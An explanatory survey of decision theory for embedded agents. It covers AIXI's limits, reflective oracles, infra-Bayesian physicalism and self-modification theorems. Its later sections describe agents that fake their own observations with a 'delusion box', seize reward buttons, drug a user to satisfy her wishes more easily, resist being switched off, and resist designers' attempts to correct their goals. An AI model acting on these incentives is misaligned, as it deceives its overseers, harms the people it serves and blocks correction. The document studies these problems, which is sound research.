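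One guarantee about AIXI's predictions still holds even if every program on its list is wrong. If an agent starts by giving a hypothesis the weight *w*, its predictions can never fall more than log₂(1/*w*) bits behind that hypothesis's predictions in total. It falls one bit behind each time it gives the actual result half the probability that the hypothesis did. AIXI gives a 20-bit program a weight of 2⁻²⁰, so it can fall at most 20 bits behind that program, however long they both predict.

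But an agent can predict well in this sense without finding out what is going on. Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over a long enough run, heads will be far ahead of tails at some point and far behind at another. The agent will therefore switch for ever between being almost certain of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

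Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realizability, including badly calibrated probabilities, mistakes about causes and bad estimates of latent variables. The last of these matters most for value learning, because people mostly value latent variables, such as a friend's happiness. An agent whose utility function valued her happiness correctly could still be permanently wrong about whether she was happy, and representing its goal differently wouldn't fix that.

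AIXI's guarantees about acting well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability. AIXI's presence in the world violates that assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself, so it can't consider a world that contains it or any other AIXI agent.

### Reasoning about agents of the same kind

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. If each player has the other's program and runs it to see what it will choose, each simulation starts another, without end.

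Adding each player's strategy to the other's list of hypotheses doesn't help. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that when the second player's list grows, her best strategy may change to one missing from the first player's list. Adding that strategy to his list may change his best strategy in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best strategies for players who use it. Game theorists call finding such a list the grain of truth problem.

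*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) made a general solution possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than *p*?", where the machine may consult the same oracle. A machine could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no", which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly *p*. It answers this machine "yes" half the time, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and either answer is acceptable.

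An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose action 0 leads to $20, with a utility of 0.8, and action 1 leads to $15, with a utility of 0.6. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4, and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. In Matching Pennies, two agents that choose like this each play heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

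The utility function in this theory is an ordinary table that gives a number for each outcome. The theory assumes a machine that returns the outcome of each action, including those the agent won't take. Reflective oracles let agents consider worlds that contain their equals, but someone still has to supply the counterfactuals that the five-and-ten agent got wrong.

This approach requires unlimited computing power. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reduce that requirement somewhat in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They show that a program can approximate a suitable oracle as closely as anyone likes, although nobody can tell at any given moment how close it has come. They also prove that players can learn to play well in any computable game, even if they don't know its rules at first. The players use Thompson sampling, which means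 picking a hypothesis at random, with likelier ones picked more often, and acting for a while as if it were true. The chance that a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches 1. This is a strong result, but the players still know everything that follows from their beliefs, so they don't have Emmy's problem of being smaller than her world.

### When AIXI predicts its own actions

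Researchers have long assumed that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In a note of the same title, Wyeth (2025) says he had looked for a solid formal proof and couldn't find one.

Joint AIXI is a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses output the whole history, including the agent's actions, rather than taking those actions as given. It therefore explains its own behaviour and the rest of the world by the same laws.

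The negative results concern a world where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some endless sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole run of rewards falls to zero as the run gets longer. AIXI's predictor always assigns that run at least some fixed positive probability, because this world is among the hypotheses it considers. AIXI's predictor can therefore outperform joint AIXI's by an unlimited margin. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the reverse is also true, but they haven't proved it.

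The positive results depend on a small correction to Joint AIXI's probabilities for what comes next. These can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output, so the correction rescales them at every step to add up to 1. If some digits in a sequence follow a computable rule, and a program can tell which digits these are, the corrected predictor becomes almost certain of those digits in the long run, however the others are chosen. It therefore learns any computable world without randomness, including the copying world, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that anything similar is true of worlds with randomness, but they leave the question open.

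These results don't settle whether joint AIXI would behave well. In the negative ones, an imaginary adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce the same sequence. The results do show that the trouble lies in the probabilities, since rescaling them was enough to make the copying world learnable without changing the goal.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

The missing probability also raises the question of how much utility the agent should assign to a history that breaks off. Some programs predict a few steps and then stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. They prove that the agent always has an optimal policy if this function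 is continuous, a property missing from Demski's button example.

One option is to treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. AIXI implicitly does this. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that it behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a state with a reward of 0, although its definition doesn't specify that reward. The other option is to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and to assume the worst.

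The choice can change what the agent does. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50 per cent chance that the history breaks off before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second and so on, so the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the break means death, the risky action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe one. If the break means ignorance, the lowest reward the agent could be getting afterwards is 1, since this world has no reward of 0. The risky action then guarantees everything the safe one does, plus an extra 1 at each step before the history breaks off. Its total value is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent chooses it.

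The death interpretation also makes the zero point matter. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action is worth −2 and the risky one is worth more, at −1/3, because dying now spares the agent further losses. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, subtracting 3 from every utility would not change the agent's preferences. Here the subtraction matters because death is also an outcome, and its value stayed at 0.

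Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence usually means death, and they accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. This failure comes from the hypotheses, but a designer who takes the death interpretation has to extend the utility function to histories that end, which changes its domain again. The extended function still takes only the agent's own actions and observations as input, so it couldn't express the commuter's wish to be dry.

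### Treating your own choice as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea behind joint AIXI into a broader theory. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, and an agent learns from its own actions as well as from what it observes. The agents give more weight to simpler universes. A universe in which two agents run the same program is simpler than one in which they run unrelated programs, so these agents expect similar agents to behave alike.

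They also choose the action that would be the best news. In Broome's game against a like-minded twin, such an agent cooperates, because it treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's. Broome counted this against using desirability to make decisions, but Meulemans and colleagues think that cooperating here is rational for an embedded agent. They also point out that today's AI models learn probabilities of this kind and don't easily distinguish evidence from causes.

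Requiring the agent to give every possible history a nonzero probability avoids dividing by zero. Adding a universe in which everything happens at random to the agent's list of hypotheses is enough to meet this requirement. If the true universe is also on the list, the agent's predictions provably converge on the truth.

These two conditions aren't enough to solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent that chooses between the bills every day has only two hypotheses. In the first, with probability 0.99, it always takes the $5 and gets $5. In the second, with probability 0.01, it takes either bill at random and gets $0, $1, $5 or $10 at random, for an average of $4. Taking the $10 would rule out the first hypothesis, so the agent expects $4 from doing so. It expects about $4.99 from taking the $5. It therefore takes the $5 every day and gets $5, as the first hypothesis predicts. Its predictions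 about what actually happens are as good as they could be, but it never learns that taking the other bill would get it $10.

Meulemans and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, and they need further conditions to show that those beliefs are right about how the agents resemble each other. Their full theory uses a far longer list of hypotheses, which includes every computable universe. In some simple ones, the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, so an agent with the full list would probably do better than the agent with two hypotheses. But that improvement would come from the prior, since the rule for choosing is the same.

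*From AGI to ASI* credits this work with letting AIXI-like agents consider themselves and each other. That seems fair, although these agents are still idealised in much the same way as AIXI.

### Changing the goal instead

We can test whether the utility function causes the failure by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a committee faces the two bills, and every member prefers $10. The committee has no single utility function, but if it searches for proofs in the same way, it will prove S and take the $5. An agent that follows the fixed rule "take the larger bill" gets the $10 without considering what would happen otherwise. But it succeeds only because the rule's author had already worked out that taking the larger bill leaves you with more money. Such rules are hard to write for an AI system that will face choices nobody foresaw.

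Counterfactuals matter to value learning whatever form the goal takes. The phone can infer what the commuter wants from her choice to cycle only if it has some estimate of what she thought would happen if she took the bus. She is embedded too, and she may have been almost certain that she would cycle. The phone has to model how she thinks about options she doesn't take, and there is no accepted theory of how people do that.

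## Keeping the utility function and replacing the probabilities

A different kind of goal wouldn't help Emmy choose. Kosoy and Alexander Appel keep the goal and replace the probabilities. Their theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, dates from late 2021 and is probably the most developed account of an agent that is part of its world and still has a utility function. Kosoy explained it more plainly in her interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

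### Judging an action by its worst case

A Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. The agent works out each action's expected utility using whichever distribution in the set is worst for that action, and then picks the action with the highest result:

$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in K} \; \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

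Here *K* is the set of distributions and *u* is an ordinary utility function on outcomes.

Suppose the commuter has two weather forecasts and no idea which to believe. One gives a 5 per cent chance of rain and the other 40 per cent. With her usual utilities, cycling is worth 9.65 under the first forecast and 7.2 under the second, and the bus is worth 8.2 under both. If she gave each forecast a probability of one half, cycling would be worth about 8.4 and she would cycle. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the bus, because cycling might be worth only 7.2. (The set also contains every mixture of the two forecasts, but no mixture is worse for her than the worse forecast.)

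This pessimism guarantees that if the real chance of rain is anywhere between 5 and 40 per cent, her expected utility is at least as high as the figure she calculated. Such a guarantee is useful to an agent too small to describe its world completely, because it holds as long as the truth lies somewhere in the set.

Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees a digit, 0 or 1, each day. Suppose the digit is 1 on 60 per cent of even days and 80 per cent of odd days, and a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A puts the chance of a 1 at 60 per cent on even days, which is correct, but at only 10 per cent on odd days. Hypothesis B puts it at 40 per cent on even days and 90 per cent on odd days. B predicts odd days so much better that the agent becomes almost certain of it, and stays wrong about even days for ever. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can give 60 per cent for even days and allow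 any probability on odd days, so nothing that happens on odd days counts against it.

Judging actions by their worst case breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Suppose the chance of rain is anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. A bet that pays 10 if it rains is worth 3 in the worst case, and so is a bet that pays 10 if it stays dry. Tossing a coin to choose between the bets is worth 5 whatever the chance of rain. The agent therefore prefers tossing the coin to taking either bet, much like Garrabrant's geometrically rational agent. The worst-case agent's preferences are still complete and transitive, because it assigns every action a number.

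### Physics without a point of view

So far the agent could still be outside its world, like Alexei. Kosoy and Appel move it inside by changing what its hypotheses describe.

AIXI's hypotheses predict its inputs, such as the pixels from its camera. The laws of physics describe particles or fields, so AIXI also needs rules for getting from those to the pixels. Kosoy and Appel call these bridge rules, and think they probably take longer to write down than the laws themselves.

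In Kosoy's example, someone covers an AI's camera with a towel, so every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that physics is normal until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. In terms of pixels, its description is only slightly longer than that of normal physics. If the addition took ten bits, AIXI would give the hypothesis about a thousandth of the weight of normal physics, and nothing AIXI saw before the towel would count against it. A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis at once, because one covered camera is a very complicated arrangement of particles with no special place in the laws of nature.

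In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis describes the world from nobody's point of view. It covers two things:

- The physical state, which is a whole history of the universe. Each hypothesis can use its own kind of state, so one may be about atoms and another about quantum fields.
- The computational universe, which assigns an output to every program. In one computational universe the program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 63, and in another it outputs 42.

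The hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs of these. It can therefore express the belief that the number on a calculator's screen depends on what 7 × 9 is, even if the agent hasn't worked out the answer. (For technical reasons, the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1.)

### Which programs the universe runs

The central mathematical tool is the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis of this kind and determines which programs the physical universe is running. A program counts as running if the physical world would look different had its output been different.

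Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen shows the real output 80 per cent of the time and a random digit otherwise. The screen shows 1 with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and 0.1 if the output is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the universe is running the program with probability at least 0.8. If the screen always showed the real output, the overlap would be zero and the program would certainly be running.

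More exactly, the bridge transform adds a third item to each pair: a set of computational universes that nothing in the physical world distinguishes. If every universe in the set gives a program the same output, the program is running. Ogren illustrates this with multiplication in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which revises the theory. If the set includes universes that disagree about 7 × 9, then nobody has ever done the multiplication on a working calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid.

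If we swap the computational universe for another in the same set, the hypothesis must still allow the result. With the screen that always shows the real output, we might start with "the output is 1 and the screen shows 1". Swapping the output gives "the output is 0 and the screen shows 1", which the hypothesis rules out. The two outputs therefore can't be in the same set, so the program is running.

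This test is one reason Kosoy thinks ordinary probabilities aren't enough. Suppose the screen is blank whatever the program does, and the agent gives each output a probability of one half. If we swap every 1 for a 0, the output is certain to be 0, but the hypothesis gave 0 a probability of only one half. So the outputs can't share a set, and the program counts as running even though nothing physical depends on it. With a single distribution, almost every program always counts as running. It only makes sense to ask whether the universe is running the program if the agent leaves the output completely open and assigns it no probability.

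The agent uses the same method to find itself. It knows its own source code and checks whether the universe is running that program on a particular input. Suppose the program will raise either its left hand or its right when it sees a red room. If the physical world described by a hypothesis would differ depending on which hand the program raises, that hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent therefore doesn't need a separate bridge rule to connect physics to its camera. It can also count a theory's explanation of the agent's existence, such as evolution, as evidence for that theory. AIXI can't do this because its hypotheses assume that it exists.

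To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the part of its hypothesis in which its own program follows that policy, and takes the worst case there. This also goes wrong if the hypothesis is a single distribution. If the agent gave taking the $10 bill a probability of 1 per cent, only that 1 per cent would remain, and because the theory counts missing probability as no loss, the agent would overrate unlikely actions. If the hypothesis instead leaves the agent's choice open, it contains a full distribution for each bill, and the agent never divides zero by zero. This removes one cause of the five-and-ten problem, though the hypothesis still has to connect each choice with the right payoff.

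### Goals about computations

Kosoy and Appel write about losses instead of utilities, which only reverses the sign. The loss function takes two inputs, the computational universe and the set of such universes that nobody could tell apart by examining the physical world. So the agent cares about which programs are running and what they output.

A physicalist agent's loss function doesn't refer to physical states, so it stays the same when the agent's model of physics changes from atoms to quantum fields. De Blanc's agent would have to translate its utility function into the new model.

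Kosoy and Appel also consider giving each hypothesis a rule for translating its physical states into the terms of the goal. Kosoy had proposed something similar in her exchange with Demski. They reject this option because such a rule is a bridge rule. A paperclip maximiser with these rules would have to take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

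Many goals can take the new form. A selfish agent wants the universe to run its own program on pleasant inputs. An agent that cares about society can treat society as one large computation and want it to go well. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and it then wants the universe to run that physics with plenty of diamond in it. Kosoy and Appel think human values are much like this, with a "theory of people" in our brains in place of a theory of diamonds. They didn't know how to extend the method to theories of physics that involve chance.

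The shared format should help with value learning. Ogren points out that agents with different sensors and motors normally have reward functions over different things, so it is hard even to define what it means for a person and an AI to want the same thing. If both have loss functions over computations, wanting the same thing means having the same loss function. But someone still has to work out which computations the commuter's wish to be dry refers to, because the theory doesn't specify them.

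The theory requires accepting computationalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for something to exist. When Filan asked whether an agent could want one thing if the world is fundamentally classical and another if it is quantum, Kosoy said that in some sense it couldn't. An agent of this kind makes no distinction between a thing and a simulation of it, so a computer that simulated happy ghosts could apparently fulfill the wish of the man who wanted ghosts to be happy. The number of identical copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy argues that there is no fact about how many there are, since a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors could count as one copy or two. Many people would reject these conclusions, and a value-learning system built on the theory would have to overrule those people or treat them as confused.

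### Wanting something not to happen

In the original theory, the agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. If the screen is blank, the two outputs can share a set, but the transform also allows each output its own set, in which case the program is running. Kosoy explains that any description of the world might leave out finer detail, so something smaller beneath the quantum fields could happen to run the program.

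An agent that judges actions by their worst case can't act on a wish for a program not to run. Suppose a hospital's AI wants a patient not to feel her operation, and assigns a loss of 10 if the universe runs the program for that pain and 0 if it doesn't. Without an anaesthetic, the loss is 10. With one, the program might still be running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is also 10 and the AI has no reason to give the anaesthetic. An AI that wanted the patient to feel the pain could act on that wish, because its loss would be 0 without the anaesthetic and 10, in the worst case, with it.

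Kosoy and Appel therefore require the loss never to rise when more programs run. They call this the monotonicity principle. If α and β are sets of computational universes that both contain the true one, γ, then

$$\alpha \subseteq \beta \;\Rightarrow\; L(\gamma, \alpha) \le L(\gamma, \beta)$$

A smaller set means that the physical world determines more outputs, so more computations are running. It follows that, if the outputs are held fixed, the worst possible result is the destruction of everything, or death in the case of a selfish agent, and adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are.

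A designer can avoid part of the problem by stating the goal positively. In Kosoy and Appel's loss functions, the agent scores the best history that the universe runs. The hospital's AI would then give the anaesthetic, because otherwise the universe would run no history in which the patient sleeps through her operation. But the AI's score would be the same if the universe also ran the painful history somewhere else.

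About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called its apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it, and said every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She and Appel had suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that someone who prefers death to a terrible life may give some probability to death not being the end. The second suggestion seems strained when a person simply wants a stranger's pain to stop. They had also argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goal would probably do nearly what the user wanted. The exceptions they found were choosing between the end of everything and something even worse, and creating separate worlds, some of them bad. These cases may be rare, but a mistake in them could be enormous, and Kosoy and Appel said the question needed more careful analysis.

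### Assuming that a program isn't running

Ogren's revision removes the monotonicity principle by changing the bridge transform. Ogren credits all of the mathematics to Kosoy, one of the theory's inventors, so the revision is not an independent check on the theory.

The new version, the conservative bridge transform, starts from the largest sets the old one allows, the ones with the fewest programs running. It then adds whatever the swapping test requires. A program counts as running only if the hypothesis contains a reason it must be running. With the blank screen, the two outputs share a set and the program isn't running. If nothing in the anaesthetised patient's world depends on the program for her pain, the hospital's AI now expects a loss of 0 with the anaesthetic and 10 without it, so it gives the anaesthetic.

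*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the new transform can produce any belief about which programs are running that meets two conditions. The true computational universe must be in the set of computational universes that the physical world doesn't distinguish between, and the agent can't be sure of a computation's result unless the universe has computed it. Such beliefs can include certainty that a particular program isn't running. The post also proves that mixtures of these beliefs meet the conditions, and treats this as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

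But under the new transform, learning more can add possibilities, whereas Kosoy and Appel had wanted it only to rule them out. In 2021 they considered a similar way to avoid monotonicity, called it cheap, and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. In Ogren's counterexample, a program outputs 1 or 2 and there is only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, which it had ruled out.

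An agent that knew nothing about how computations relate to physics would thus be confident that nothing was being computed. This mistake would be dangerous if the agent were supposed to prevent suffering. An agent with a reasonable range of more informative hypotheses might do better, but nobody has proved that it would.

The larger gap concerns learning. A regret bound limits how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. Kosoy told Filan that the original article proved no such bounds, although she thought simple ones were within reach if an experiment that lost little utility could reveal which universe the agent was in. Ogren calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Kosoy suspects the old difficulty will return there, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. The hospital's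 AI could have the right goal and still never gather enough evidence to act on it.

Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for these agents. The agent would first run thought experiments on an internal computer, learning about mathematics instead of physics, before acting on the outside world. This avoids experimenting on the physical world in ways that can't be undone. The definition is not yet backed by a theorem, and it ignores the side effects of the thought experiments. Kosoy has also renamed the theory "formal computational realism", partly because a physical theory is meaningless in it without beliefs about computations.

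### The terms on which the function survives

If this theory is roughly correct, embeddedness doesn't require giving up utility functions. The function gets a new domain and the averaging changes, which are the two smallest of the five degrees of change. The agent's ranking has no gaps, and the agent never has to value events without an underlying function. One formal theory is enough to refute the claim that an embedded agent can't have a utility function, if the theory really describes an embedded agent.

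It mostly does. The agent's program still takes a fixed kind of input and returns a fixed kind of output, but neither the hypotheses nor the loss function depends on that input or output. The published mathematics covers only finite sets of programs and physical states. This seems a minor limitation because, according to both posts, the results should extend to infinite sets.

Changing the averaging causes more trouble for value learning. If the commuter takes the bus when her forecasts disagree, she may care more about staying dry than her usual utilities suggest, or she may have her usual utilities and be judging by the worst case. If she is judging by the worst case, a system that assumes she averages will infer the wrong utilities. Even a system that learns her utilities correctly will sometimes put her on the bus when she would have cycled, if it judges by the worst case and she doesn't.

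People may also not be the kind of agent the theory describes. Kosoy has considered a variant in which the AI treats itself as an ordinary part of the universe but gives its user a special place. The loss function then applies to the user's actions and observations, and she can want something not to happen. The AI again needs bridge rules, this time for the user, so it might come to believe a strange hypothesis about her place in the world. Kosoy thinks this is tolerable because the user would find the same hypothesis convincing.

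The theory also assumes that the agent can trust its memory. Someone might run the agent's program with invented memories, so Kosoy and Appel have the agent take responsibility only for choices that follow from its real experiences. Without this restriction, the agent could never rely on what it had learned. Ogren likewise says that formal guarantees will require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. But Emmy's memory is stored in the world she is changing, along with her source code and her loss function.

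## Testing stability when the agent can change itself

Embeddedness also provides an argument for utility functions. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue the same one. Emmy can rewrite her own code, so she needs a reason not to rewrite her goals too, and a utility function seems to provide one. Armstrong also chose a utility function for stability. The argument works only if having a utility function makes an agent keep it, and it is much weaker if some other kind of goal would be just as stable.

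### Four agents with a delusion box

An agent that is part of its world can probably find a way to tamper with its own sensors. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program, which can replace the next observation with anything the agent likes. Ring and Orseau offered the box to four agents similar to AIXI, which differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

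The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it would otherwise average a reward of *r*, it starts using the box, at the latest, when it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to the box existing. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

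The goal-seeking agent recognises its goal by a pattern in its observations, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose reaching the goal in the world takes 20 steps, but matching the pattern takes only three observations. Reaching the goal is then worth 2⁻²⁰, and faking the observations is worth 2⁻³ if the box exists. The agent will therefore try the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 131,072.

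The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box show it something trivial to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It already knows what its own program will make the box show, so it learns more by looking at the world. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent won't use the box consistently.

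All four agents have utility functions, so having one isn't enough to keep an agent interested in the world. The function's inputs matter more. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the problem because it values information, but it would work poorly as the commuter's phone because it would care about learning whether she gets wet, not about keeping her dry.

An agent that has fooled itself may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can read and change the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent can then get a reward of 1 forever, as long as its code stays intact. In a simplified case, where the only possible replacement for its code is a program that always gets a reward of 0, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off. Ring and Orseau present most of these claims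 as arguments, not as theorems.

### Evaluating plans with the current goal

Suppose AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want, a problem known as wireheading. The same problem arises if the programmers replace the button with a box inside the agent that watches the world and issues rewards, even if the box is intelligent and punishes attempts to tamper with it. A clever enough agent whose goal is a high output from the box will take control of it.

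Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agents instead predict what each plan would lead to and run the prediction through the box as it is now. One plan might be to rewire the box so that it always outputs 10. The current box might give 0 to a future in which the agent does this and nothing useful, so the agent would have no reason to carry out the plan. Demski and Garrabrant say that a reward-seeking agent works against every other safeguard one tries, but that this problem vanishes with observation-utility agents.

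That claim needs a qualification, because Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a fixed utility function and still fools itself. Its function takes only observations as input, and fake ones look exactly like real ones. The input must include enough information about a plan to distinguish the two. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a utility function can also take the agent's actions as input, so it can give a low score to any history in which the agent programs the box.

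Value learning brings the problem back in another form. Dewey's agents can be uncertain about their utility function and learn it over time. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that such an agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates as it acts and observes. It judges each possible future by the distribution it would have if that future came about. Its rule is roughly

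$$\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where *h* is a possible history and *U* a possible utility function.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. Suppose an agent expects to score 6 out of 10 at satisfying a woman's present wishes. If she took the drug, the agent could keep supplying it and satisfy her new wishes completely, for a score of 10. Whether the agent drugs her depends on its rule for *P*(*U* | *h*). If the rule gives the most weight to whatever she wants at the end of the history, drugging her scores 10 and leaving her undrugged scores 6. If the rule treats her behaviour on the drug as no evidence about what she wants now, drugging her might score close to 0.

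The agent does not change its own goal or take over its reward in either case. Its goal refers to a person, who is part of the world the agent can change. Armstrong gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to influence which values it learns. Indifference removes the agent's reason to drug her, but alone it gives the agent no reason to stop someone else from doing so.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

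Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In their model each action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the utility function or the policy that the agent will use at the next step. (A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history.) The agent can make any change to itself at any time. They define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
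- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts that it will keep acting on its current policy, whatever changes it makes.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its current utility function and predicts that it will act on the policy it will actually have.

The realistic agent gives an action *a* after history *h* the value

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi'}(h')\,\right]$$

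Here *u*ₜ is the current utility function, *h*′ is the history after the action and the next observation, and *π*′ is the policy the action puts in place. *V* is the value of continuing with that policy, still measured by *u*ₜ. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The ignorant agent's formula replaces *π*′ with the current policy, and the hedonistic agent's replaces *u*ₜ with the next step's utility function.

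In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and values winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. Suppose it has ten games left, counts them equally, and wins 60 per cent of its games as long as it cares about winning. After submitting the command, it would value all moves equally and win only 5 per cent of its games.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
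|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | Keeps |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For a hedonistic agent, always setting its utility to the maximum is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to changing itself and staying the same, so it may ruin itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by its original utility function. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and judges the future by its current utility function.

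To prove the theorem for the realistic agent, suppose it considers a new policy that would act badly, by its current utility function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so switching to this policy has a lower expected value than keeping a good one. An optimal agent therefore won't switch. The theorem applies only to situations the agent actually gets into, and a new policy might still act badly in others.

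Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since its formula measures exactly what they count as performance. The other two theorems are perhaps more useful as warnings. According to the paper, agents designed on Alexei's assumption that actions can't affect the agent itself are typically ignorant.

A realistic agent can still accept improvements. Suppose another rewrite has a 90 per cent chance of raising the chess agent's win rate to 80 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it to 5 per cent. With the rewrite, the agent expects to win 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 7.25 games out of ten, so it accepts the change. The designers don't have to list which changes are allowed.

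### What the proofs take for granted

Hibbard had proved a similar result by contradiction in 2012. If switching policies now were strictly better for the agent, the new policy would have to do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But the agent's current policy already picks the best option available after that observation, including any switch worth making.

Hibbard's proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it changes itself only for a strict improvement, and that its environment can't read or write its program. Everitt and colleagues drop the assumption of strict improvement. They note that Hibbard proved only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, which is true even of ignorant agents.

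The assumption about discounting matters. Suppose an agent prefers $12 in 31 days to $10 in 30 days, but would always take $10 today over $12 tomorrow. It has a reason to rewrite itself now so that on day 30 it will wait for the $12.

The assumption about the environment is harder for an embedded agent to satisfy. In the card game described earlier, Alice does better on average if she never shows a card, because Bob can predict what she will do. If she could edit her program before the game, she would make herself keep her cards hidden, which would change how she chooses but not her goal of losing as little money as possible. Everitt and colleagues exclude cases like this by assuming that the agent's observations don't depend on its changes to itself.

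They also assume that the agent knows what each change will do, and their theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its inputs. The realistic chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins.

Even where the theorem holds, its result may be unwelcome. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If value learning works by changing the agent's utility function, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since trying new things usually lowers expected utility.

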